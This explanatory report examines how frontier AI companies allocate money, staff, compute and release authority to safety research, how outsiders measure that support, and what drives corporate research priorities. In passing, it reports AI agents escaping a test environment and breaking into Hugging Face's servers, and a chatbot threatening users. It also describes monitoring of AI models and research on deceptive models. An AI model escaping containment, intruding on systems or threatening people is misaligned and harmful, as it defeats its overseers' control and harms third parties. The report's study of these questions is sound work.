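# Raising corporate support for AI safety research: what drives company priorities and what persuading influential staff can achieve

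## What corporate support for safety research is, and who decides on it

AI safety research is the search for ways to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Much of it takes place inside the companies that build the systems. The best known of the frontier companies, which train the most capable models, are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Frontier companies have the newest models and the computing power to study them, while most outsiders see a model only after its release. The amount of safety research therefore depends a good deal on how much of it a few companies decide to support. Some outsiders and employees hope to raise that amount by persuading influential people inside the companies. Sceptics expect commercial incentives to determine how much research the companies support,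 whatever those people believe.

### Safety research and Responsible AI

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) uses "safe AI development" to mean building systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks of misuse or accident. This covers more than alignment, the work of making a system act as its developer intends. For instance, testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is safety research even if the model behaves as intended. As an illustration of "large-scale", OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the risk of a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Its risk categories are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model.

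Responsible AI is a different line of work from safety research, and in most companies it is older. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024) applies the term to fair machine learning, AI ethics and algorithmic bias. Companies usually also include privacy, transparency and accountability.

Responsible AI work and safety research rarely share a team because the first fits naturally beside product and legal departments and the second beside the people who train models. At a bank that uses an algorithm to score loan applicants, for example, Responsible AI staff might check whether the algorithm turns down people from one ethnic group more often than equally creditworthy people from another. They would need the bank's customer data and a lawyer who knows lending rules, and they would have to finish before the product goes live. In a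 safety experiment that OpenAI published in December 2023, researchers used a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. The weaker model stood in for humans, who may one day have to oversee systems more capable than themselves. The experiment had no product, customer or launch date, and the researchers needed several models and many chips.

Safety research and commercial research overlap. Delaney and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots more useful. A company can spend heavily on this kind of research without anyone having to persuade it.

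The distinction also affects how well the evidence applies to safety research. In 2023, Wang and colleagues interviewed 16 people at 13 companies, in fields such as banking, healthcare, entertainment and electronics, about what had moved their employers to take Responsible AI more seriously. Their reports about budgets and managers probably partly apply to safety research, but a bank that fears a discrimination lawsuit has a motive that a laboratory studying hypothetical future systems may lack.

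### What a company can give, and who gives it

Corporate support takes several forms, and the table shows which people usually control each one. Most of the public detail comes from OpenAI and, for release decisions, Anthropic, so other companies may divide the work differently.

| Form of support | What it means in practice | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Team budgets, grants to outside researchers | Executives and the board |
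| Authority over releases | Power to delay or stop a model | The chief executive or a named officer, under the board |
| Staff | Posts, and permission to spend working time on safety | Research leads, within their budgets |
| Computing power | A share of the company's chips | Research leads and senior executives |
| Access to models | Use of unreleased models and internal records | Research leads and security staff |
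| Time before launch | Weeks for testing and repair | Product managers |
| Permission to publish | Clearance for papers and for talks with outsiders | Legal and communications staff, with research leads |

Of these, computing power causes the hardest bargaining. Companies rarely disclose how they divide it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, with only about 10% going to the final training runs of released models. A safety team has to draw on the rest, which went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told taekim in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company's most intense internal conversations are about who gets computing power. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, helps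 decide. Core Memory Podcast's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) describes the job as ranking about 300 internal projects in a laboratory of 500 people.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team named Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team drew on the ordinary computing budget, which leaders reassess every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews, but half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that leaders routinely refused its requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. One of these people said nobody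 had ever defined how to count the 20%, so it could have meant 5% a year or almost nothing until the fourth year. Tech Brew, citing a *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's actual share at 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not answer his questions, but the two accounts agree that the promise gave the team no firm claim on the ordinary computing budget.

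Control over releases is easier to trace, because companies publish rules for it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and provides the resources for any further safeguards. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them, so the group cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can hold back a major release until it is satisfied, according to an OpenAI (2025) update on the company's voluntary commitments.

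Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version of July 2026, requires a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves the relevant development and deployment decisions and oversees whether the policy gets sufficient resources. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the company's directors. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, both the board and the Trust must approve when the case for going ahead rests partly on how little danger a model adds to what already exists elsewhere. On paper, winning over one safety official therefore counts for more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, where the same official could only advise. The policy doesn't record how often the officer has refused anything.

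When executives act, they can shift resources quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In August the company reported early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the top tier of its risk scale. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company responded by pausing one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, putting a longer hold on its largest planned run, and adding monitoring that uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. It also gave safety and alignment projects priority on the newly secured systems. Fortune (2026) called it the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

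However, pausing a project does not by itself give safety researchers its chips. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2%, while the computing power used for other models rose by 17.2%. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), that rise offset about 85% of the drop, as researchers found other uses for the chips. A company can also spend a great deal on monitoring and secure systems without helping its research on future risks, because these are safeguards for present models.

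Product managers control how much time teams have, and a manager who fully agrees with a safety argument may still have no time to give. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research by Ali and others, who found that product launches took priority over ethics work in technology companies. In Wang and colleagues' own interviews, one person remarked that trade-offs never came as explicit numbers, only as questions such as how long a team could work on something.

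Legal and communications staff get involved at the end, when researchers want to publish or speak with outsiders. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some safety work private. Delaney and colleagues mention techniques that would improve a competitor's models, results of interest to foreign governments, and defences that attackers could study. Sometimes work also goes unpublished because nobody wants to write the paper. An interviewee at a social media company told Wang and colleagues that the company kept quiet about its Responsible AI work because it feared that any public claim might attract bad press. At OpenAI, lawyers also run the process for updating the framework the company uses to meet its legal safety duties.

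Staff can lose their jobs over rules on what they may share. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 over what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company's stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the researchers believe the company put its corporate interests before safety, and that OpenAI denies the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

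### Two kinds of company

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon pay for AI largely with money from older businesses such as advertising, software, retail and cloud computing. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investors and on selling access to their models. Google DeepMind trains frontier models as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but it is part of a company that earns most of its money from other businesses.

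Where the money comes from affects whom a persuader has to reach. In a large technology firm, advertising profits can fund a research group for years, but the executives who set its budget have many other businesses to think about and may give AI safety little attention. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic focus almost entirely on AI, but they also have to show investors growth, and computing power used for safety research cannot serve paying customers at the same time. While OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, it absorbed the cost of its new safety monitoring instead of charging customers for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

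Investment and cloud contracts tie the two groups together. Microsoft has put more than $11 billion into OpenAI, according to The Information, and Amazon joined OpenAI's investors in 2026. Amazon and Google both hold stakes in Anthropic and rent it computing power. Part of what the large firms invest returns to them as payment for chips and data centres, and they also compete with the companies they fund. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. A frontier company that slows down for safety therefore affects its partners' income as well as its own, and those partners have plenty of other uses for their chips.

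Values may have the opposite effect. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motive for the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. But their analysis leaves out company values, partly because they could not tell how those values would affect which research companies choose, and partly because profit may matter more as the sums of money grow.

### From an argument to a lasting change

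The hope of raising corporate support through persuasion is really five claims in a row:

1. An argument reaches an influential person, someone who controls resources or whom the company could not easily replace.
2. That person's belief changes.
3. The person acts on the new belief at work.
4. The company moves staff, money, computing power or authority as a result.
5. The change survives competition and the next reorganisation.

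Each link can fail on its own, so the following sections test them separately. If each of the five links had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These figures are invented, but in general a persuader can be likely to succeed at every stage and still usually fail overall.

Reaching the right person can be difficult even for colleagues. Wang and colleagues cite an interviewee in finance who had heard that outside advisers find it easier to push things through than insiders do. People who hear the case for safety research may still disagree with it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has spent a decade around safety researchers, yet he told the *New Yorker*, as quoted by Tech Brew, that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff". People who do agree may avoid speaking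 openly. Kahn's sources would speak only anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company.

The Superalignment team got past the earlier links and failed at the fourth. Its leaders, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and senior researcher Jan Leike, believed in the work and had won a public promise of computing power, but OpenAI did not deliver it. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman, lost, and stopped coming to work. No one else on the team had enough standing to argue for its allocation. One source disagreed and said the shortage dated from the start, which would make Sutskever's absence a smaller part of the explanation and the company's priorities a larger one. OpenAI dissolved the team of about 25 in May 2024, within a year of announcing it.

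Reorganisation can undo a gain without anyone deciding against safety. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied that the team still existed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), neither side disputed that biological and cyber risks were now handled by senior staff in separate teams.

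Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety rules depend partly on what their competitors do. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its rivals, it commits to delaying a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them, provided that it says so publicly, overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and it stays more protective than the rival. According to The Next Web, Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's August measures looked genuine, but expected that whether they last would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

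Companies can also shift resources without anyone having persuaded them. The August pause came within weeks of an embarrassing break-in, although Fortune reported that OpenAI told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Years of argument by safety staff may have prepared the company to respond as it did, or the incident alone may have been enough. Outsiders can't easily tell which, so a rise in support after a leader's change of mind is weak evidence that the change of mind caused it.

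## Measuring how much a company supports safety research

Showing that a company has raised its support for safety research requires knowing how much support it gave before. Companies rarely publish that figure, so outsiders count visible signs such as publications, staff and job advertisements, and infer the rest from leaks and financial filings. Most of these counts exist for only one date, so they provide a rough baseline but can't show whether support has changed.

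### Publications

Publications are the easiest to count, because companies post them on their own websites. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), Lennart Finke collected the titles and dates in January 2026 of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. The records start in 2016 for OpenAI, 2021 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepMind. Finke then used a language model, Gemini Flash 3, to estimate from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, capabilities (making models more powerful) or something else. Finke rounded each safety estimate to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to see how the share of safety publications changed over time.

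OpenAI's share rose, DeepMind's rose slightly, and Anthropic's fell steadily. Anthropic's fall surprised Finke because people in AI safety generally rank it first of the three. Finke concluded that this reputation mostly dates from around 2023, and that someone judging only current output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

The number of posts is small for such a conclusion. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so moving one from "other" to "safety" would change a typical year's safety share by about 17 percentage points. Finke reposted the analysis on a discussion forum with a warning that the companies' margins of error overlap or nearly overlap. Rounding adds more error. If the language model gave each of ten posts a 40% chance of being about safety, the best guess would be four safety posts, but the count would be zero.

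Titles and labels can also mislead. On OpenAI's *Safety* news page, the "Safety" label covers both a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads and a report on new protections for teenagers. The report is closer to Responsible AI than to safety research. The page also lists a cybersecurity model that OpenAI calls "aligned" in the title but labels as a product.

One forum reader pointed out that the count had missed many of Anthropic's safety posts, which appear only on a separate alignment site. Finke agreed that a second version should include them. If Anthropic moved more of its safety work to that site over the years, that could explain some or all of the apparent decline. Another objection was that DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its Gemini language models, so safety may be a larger share of the work among the people who build its frontier models than it is across DeepMind's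 publications.

The most serious objection is that all three companies publish little of the research that makes their language models more capable, because competitors could use it. Finke had expected companies to publish successful results after about six months, but a reader replied that they rarely share them at all. A company that publishes its safety work and keeps its other work secret will look more devoted to safety than it is, and it could raise its safety share just by publishing less of its other work.

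Finke suggests counting preprints instead of blog posts and weighting them by number of authors, which would at least make the count a closer measure of effort. Publication counts are probably most useful for judging one narrow form of support, permission to publish, but even then they need to be checked against what staff report. Safety researchers Finke knows at DeepMind described more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish, even though DeepMind's safety share was rising slightly.

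### Staff and job advertisements

Staff numbers are a closer measure of what a company spends. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and called the underlying figures "a rough estimate". The figures come second-hand from *Safety's rounding error*, in the news digest Mentat, which gives about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

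According to Mentat, Olson did not disclose a counting method or define a safety role. Alignment researchers, policy staff, content moderators and people who attack models to find weaknesses all do some kind of safety work, so a count that included all of them would be much larger than a count of safety researchers alone.

Companies also differ widely from the average. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three. If both numbers come from the same count, Anthropic and DeepMind had only about 170 between them. That would be odd given Anthropic's reputation, and it may just mean that OpenAI's figure includes more kinds of work.

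For the same reason, comparing the 200 with the roughly 25 people on OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2024 does not show that safety staff had grown eightfold. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) used yet another definition when it reported that nearly half of the company's "AGI safety" staff had left. Staff who prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks, are only some of the people a broader count would include.

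Company growth can lower the share of staff who work on safety even if the safety team stays the same size. The Information reported that in 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770 late in the year. Anthropic would have needed three and a half times as many safety staff to keep their share constant. According to the Intelligibberish blog post *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), OpenAI plans to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, nearly double the number in March. If it did and kept 200 safety staff, their share would fall from about 5% to 2.5%.

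Headcounts are also becoming a weaker measure of research effort. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company expects such systems to work on safety too. A team of 20 with enough computing power to run many of these systems could get more done than a team of 50 without it.

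Job advertisements suggest where a company wants to grow. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, classified the open roles at the leading companies in early March 2026. Over the previous year, the share in sales and related work had risen from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Much of the growth was in technical roles that help customers put AI to use. Research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

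The absolute numbers are not large. OpenAI had 21 openings for chip development, which Denain and Hutcheson give as 3% of its list. That implies roughly 700 openings in total, including about 50 in research and nearly 200 in sales. The analysis has no category for safety. Most safety research posts presumably fall under research, which would make them a fraction of those 50, but some may fall under engineering or policy.

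The number of job advertisements can also differ from the number of hires. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one listing for a research engineer might lead to ten hires, one or none, and that a team with 20 openings might be large and growing or might not exist yet. A rising share of advertisements for sales doesn't show that safety hiring fell, because Anthropic could have advertised more safety posts than the year before while increasing its sales posts faster.

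Companies also differ in which work they do in-house, which distorts comparisons of both job openings and headcounts. Google's sales organisation sells DeepMind's models, so DeepMind lists few sales jobs and its openings look more research-heavy than OpenAI's. xAI had 27 openings for people to produce and label training data, work that other companies tend to outsource. Bringing such work in-house lowers the share of a company's jobs that are in safety, even if its safety team stays the same size.

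### Computing power

OpenAI's pledge to its Superalignment team is the best-known attempt to put a number on computing power for safety. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", as quoted in Fortune (2024). Fortune reported, based on anonymous sources, that the team never got it. Quartz reported the same but relied on Fortune's sources, so its article is not separate confirmation.

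The words "to date" tied the promise to OpenAI's computing capacity in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts that capacity at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity, 0.04 gigawatts, would have been about 7% of the total at the end of 2024 and 2% at the end of 2025. Newer chips also do more computation for the same electricity, so the share of computation at the end of 2025 would have been nearer 1.5%. A company could therefore have kept this promise while safety's share of its computing power fell by more than nine-tenths.

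However, growth does not explain the team's small share, because OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. If capacity grew at a steady rate that year, it was about 0.3 gigawatts in May. The table compares three readings of the pledge with what the team reportedly got. It assumes that the computing power OpenAI had "secured" by July 2023 was about what it was using at the end of that year. If OpenAI also meant chips it had ordered but not yet received, the pledge was larger.

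| Reading of the pledge | Team's share of OpenAI's capacity in May 2024 |
|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 capacity, available throughout | About 13% |
| The same fifth spread over four years, or 5% a year | About 3% |
| Most of it in the later years | Could be close to zero |
| Share reported by the *New Yorker* | 1–2% |

The reported share is less than the first two readings require, so OpenAI could say it was keeping its promise only under the third. If the 1–2% that Tech Brew cites is a share of the number of chips, the team's share of computing power was even lower, because its chips were the oldest.

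The size of a percentage commitment also depends on which total it refers to. Companies use computing power both for research and for inference, which means running finished models for customers. OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024, according to press reports used by Epoch AI, and Denain and Wu estimate that about $5 billion went to research and development. A fifth of the total would have been about $1.4 billion, or 27% of the research budget, so a promise of "20% of our compute" is considerably more generous than one of "20% of our research compute", though the two are easy to confuse.

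Outsiders can estimate a company's total computing capacity. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 1.25 and 2.19 million. Such estimates start from electricity use and cloud bills, which cover every team, so they can't show how much of the capacity went to safety researchers.

Computing power for monitoring is a separate category. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes sealed-off environments for models under research, close monitoring of the models OpenAI's own staff use, and protections against misuse once a model is public. Such monitoring usually involves a second AI model that checks what the first is doing. The second model has to run whenever the first does, so the cost rises with use. A company that gains customers will therefore spend more on monitoring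 even if it hasn't made safety a higher priority.

Research computing supports experiments that no current product needs. For example, a safety team might train a model to hide a flaw and then test whether a new method can find it. Such experiments compete with other research projects for chips, and leaders can turn them down without immediate harm to any product. The computing a company allots to them is therefore a better sign of what it is willing to give up for safety.

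The two are easy to confuse at OpenAI because Constantin also gives a figure of 20% for the August 2026 monitoring, meaning that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used by the work monitored. If a company monitored all its work at that rate, monitoring would take a sixth of its total computing power. The company could then report that sixth as safety spending without running any safety experiments.

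### Money

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must disclose its finances, so Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, was a chance to learn what one frontier company spends on safety. The filing describes Anthropic's legal duty, as a public benefit corporation, to balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people it affects and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

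The headline figures in Anthropic's S-1 don't show how much it spends on safety research, though a figure may appear elsewhere in the long document. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports computing as a single item for the first half of 2026 and doesn't divide it between safety research, other research and serving customers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) examines the filing closely, but none of its ten main points is a safety budget. Lansing's *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (2026) pays particular attention to every mention of safety, including warnings to investors that a safety incident could badly damage the business and that the regulation Anthropic favours could slow its growth.

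The lack of a prominent spending figure doesn't mean that Anthropic spends little on safety. Mowshowitz thinks the company is playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, because it wants to look like a normal business to investors. If he is right, a company preparing to sell shares may have a reason to make its safety spending less visible, though it would have a reason to make that spending more visible when recruiting safety researchers.

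The filing does show how fast a safety budget has to grow to keep its share of computing expense. Anthropic's computing expense was $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025, so it rose 3.8-fold in a year. If computing spending on safety research had tripled over the same period, its share would still have fallen by about a fifth.

### How one company can double and halve its support

Suppose a company employs 1,000 people, including 50 safety researchers. Two years later it employs 4,000, including 100 safety researchers. Most of the new staff work in sales and customer support. The numbers in the table are invented.

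| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Research staff, including safety | 400 | 800 |
| Safety researchers | 50 | 100 |
| Safety researchers as a share of all staff | 5% | 2.5% |
| Safety researchers as a share of research staff | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Chips for all research | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Chips for safety research | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Safety's share of research chips | 10% | 5% |
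| Chips per safety researcher | 20 | 30 |

A company could double its safety team and give each member 50% more computing power while safety researchers' share of the whole company halved and their share of the research department stayed the same. An executive could truthfully report the growth, and a critic could truthfully report the halved share.

To judge whether persuasion worked, it is most useful to compare safety with the company's other research, because research leaders choose between the two. By that standard, the company gave safety the same priority in hiring and a lower one in allocating chips. Safety's share of all staff mainly reflects how many salespeople the company hired. Absolute numbers still matter, since 100 researchers can study more problems than 50. But if risks grow as a company trains more powerful models, a safety team that doubles while research computing grows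 sixfold may not be keeping up with them.

### What a company would have to disclose

Someone would also need to check any published figures. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Those subjects don't include budgets, but the arrangement does include a secure on-site workspace and discussions with employees. A company could use a similar arrangement to let outsiders compare its claims about safety resources with its payroll and chip records.

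To make a rise in support verifiable, a company would have to disclose the following for at least two years:

1. Its definition of safety research, with a list of borderline work such as human-feedback training and protections for teenagers. If the definition changes, the company should recalculate the earlier figures.
2. The number of full-time safety researchers, next to the totals for research staff and for all staff on the same date.
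3. The computing power that safety researchers actually used, by type of chip, next to the total for research. Promised amounts and monitoring should appear separately.
4. How much computing power safety teams asked for and how much of it they received.
5. Spending on safety research inside the company, with grants to outsiders on a separate line.
6. How many safety papers staff submitted for clearance, and how many the company approved, delayed or refused.
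7. The name of an outside body that checked these figures against internal records, and any records the company did not let it see.

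## What drives research priorities at large technology firms

A company that pays for safety research receives only part of the benefit, through things like higher sales and fewer lawsuits. This part is called the private return. The rest, called spillover, goes to competitors and the public. A company that cares only about profit compares a project's cost with its private return, so it may turn down research worth several times its cost to the world.

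Human-feedback training has a high private return because it makes chatbots more useful, and customers pay for that. Suppose a company's researchers discover that a common training method sometimes produces models that deceive their developers. The company benefits from fixing its own models, but once it publishes the discovery, competitors can avoid the method without having paid for the research, and most of the people the discovery protects will never be the company's customers.

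### A worked example

Suppose a company spends s million dollars on a safety research programme, which earns it 20√s million dollars and gives everyone else benefits worth 40√s million. These numbers are invented. The square root means that returns diminish, so doubling the benefits takes four times the spending.

If the company spends s million dollars, its profit is 20√s − s million dollars. One more million brings in about 10/√s million (the derivative of 20√s), so the company keeps spending until that falls to the one million it costs. This happens when √s = 10, or at $100 million of spending.

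The total benefit to the company and everyone else is 60√s, so spending one more million dollars adds about $30/√s million in benefit. This equals the $1 million cost when √s = 30, so the best amount for society is $900 million, nine times what the company chooses.

Leaders may care about outsiders. If they value a benefit to outsiders at w times the same benefit to their company, they act as if the return were (20 + 40w)√s and spend until √s = 10 + 20w. With a weight of one tenth, √s = 12 and they spend $144 million. With a weight of one quarter, √s = 15 and they spend $225 million.

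| How leaders weigh outsiders' benefit | Spending ($m) | Company's profit ($m) | Benefit to others ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| One tenth of their own | 144 | 96 | 480 |
| One quarter of their own | 225 | 75 | 600 |
| Equally with their own | 900 | −300 | 1,200 |

A small amount of concern for others costs a company little profit. Moving from the first row to the second gains outsiders $80 million and costs the company $4 million of profit, because extra spending just past the profit-maximising level almost pays for itself. Further spending recovers less of its cost, and above $400 million the whole programme loses money.

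A government could also raise the private return, for example by buying AI systems only from companies that do this research. If that raised the return by half, to 30√s, the company would stop when √s = 15 and spend $225 million. The rule would have the same effect on spending as persuading leaders to give outsiders a weight of one quarter, but it would be likely to last longer. If a new chief executive cared only about profit, spending would stay at $225 million under the rule but fall back to $100 million if it had depended on persuasion.

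The example leaves out how rivals respond. They might use the findings and cut their own research, or overtake the company while it uses some of its chips for safety experiments. The example also assumes that leaders can spend as they like, but investors may limit how much profit leaders can give up.

Nobody knows the private return in advance, so leaders have to guess it. Persuasion can therefore work by changing their guess, without making anyone more altruistic. If leaders who care only about profit came to believe that the return was 30√s instead of 20√s, perhaps because they had underestimated what an accident would cost them, they would also raise spending to $225 million.

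How much a company gives up for safety research also depends on what that research displaces. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator limits how much service customers can lose and how long progress can be delayed. In one scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if development runs at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers it to 51%. In a milder scenario, the chance falls from 25% to 14%. Of the rules Gan tested, the best one that also cut capability research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

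These percentages depend on guesses about how quickly safety research reduces danger, a rate nobody has measured. Still, Gan's comparison suggests that safety teams could gain a lot of computing power without taking it from the researchers they usually compete with. It would come from the share used by paying customers, and a company acting without a regulator would lose that income.

### Which safety topics companies chose

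If private return matters, companies can be expected to favour the kinds of safety research that help their business. In the fullest count, Delaney and colleagues found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them into 11 topics.

| Topic | What the research tries to do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, including where people struggle to judge | 31 | 39% |
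| Mechanistic interpretability | Explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Keep models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | Detect and reduce attempts to gain power or resources | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Make models report what they believe | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Find new ways of building AI that are safer from the start | 2 | 3% |
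| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from models | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | Build deliberately flawed models in order to study the flaws | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% |
| Control | Prevent harm even if a model works against its developer | 0 | 0% |

The first four topics account for 86% of the papers. To explain the pattern, Delaney and colleagues looked at reputation, regulation and usefulness as incentives. Research that makes a product more useful already brings the company a private return. Reputation and regulation can turn some of the spillover into private return, because customers and skilled staff may prefer a safe company and governments may require safe products.

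Companies have commercial, reputational and legal reasons to work on human feedback, because it makes chatbots more helpful, less likely to offend, and less likely to produce output that a law might prohibit. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the versions that already worked and to do less on speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Robustness is also clearly useful commercially. Microsoft's Bing chatbot embarrassed the company when it threatened users under the name "Sydney", and a more robust system would have avoided that.

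Incentives can also affect the quality of a company's research. A company has good reason to develop safety evaluations, since passing them supports its claim that a model is safe. But it may prefer tests that look rigorous and are easy to pass. Higher spending on evaluations could therefore improve safety less than expected.

For some topics, the private return could even be negative. A company that builds a deceptive model to study deception may alarm the public and encourage new regulation. The research also creates a record that the company knew its products might be unsafe, which could make a court more likely to find it negligent after an accident. Companies have less incentive to study multi-agent safety for a different reason, which is that it is hard to say who is to blame when several companies' systems cause harm together.

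Commercial incentives explain interpretability research less well. Most customers never see it, and its commercial benefits are indirect, although it helps with hiring and with rules that require AI decisions to be explainable. Delaney and colleagues suggest that its large share of papers may reflect Anthropic's values and history, because Anthropic wrote 12 of the 17 or 19 interpretability papers (they give both totals). But their search also favoured Anthropic. They acknowledged in a forum discussion that it had missed Google DeepMind papers that the company's website did not link to and whose titles lacked the search keywords.

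The zero for multi-agent safety is also too low. DeepMind had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems, and the search missed DeepMind's published set of tests for cooperation between AI systems. The top of the ranking is probably right, because a few missed papers would not bring multi-agent safety close to the 31 on human feedback. The incentives analysis is weaker evidence, because Delaney and colleagues judged the incentives themselves and already knew how many papers each topic had. An incentive that seems to explain a topic's share may not be the real reason for it.

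### How the predictions have held up

Delaney and colleagues' predictions are a better test. They predicted that companies would probably continue to neglect model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, all of which had few or no papers. No later count uses the same 11 topics, but there is some evidence on each of the three.

The prediction about safety by design looks right. Safety by design includes agent foundations, the attempt to define ideas such as "agency" and "optimisation" mathematically. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, while work on robustness, defence, limiting capabilities and modelling threats rose from 18% to 60%. These figures cover universities as well as companies, and the 17.6% may come from a very small sample, since 6 papers out of 34 would give that figure. The decline may also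 have little to do with profit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that once led this work, moved away from it because it doubted that results would come in time.

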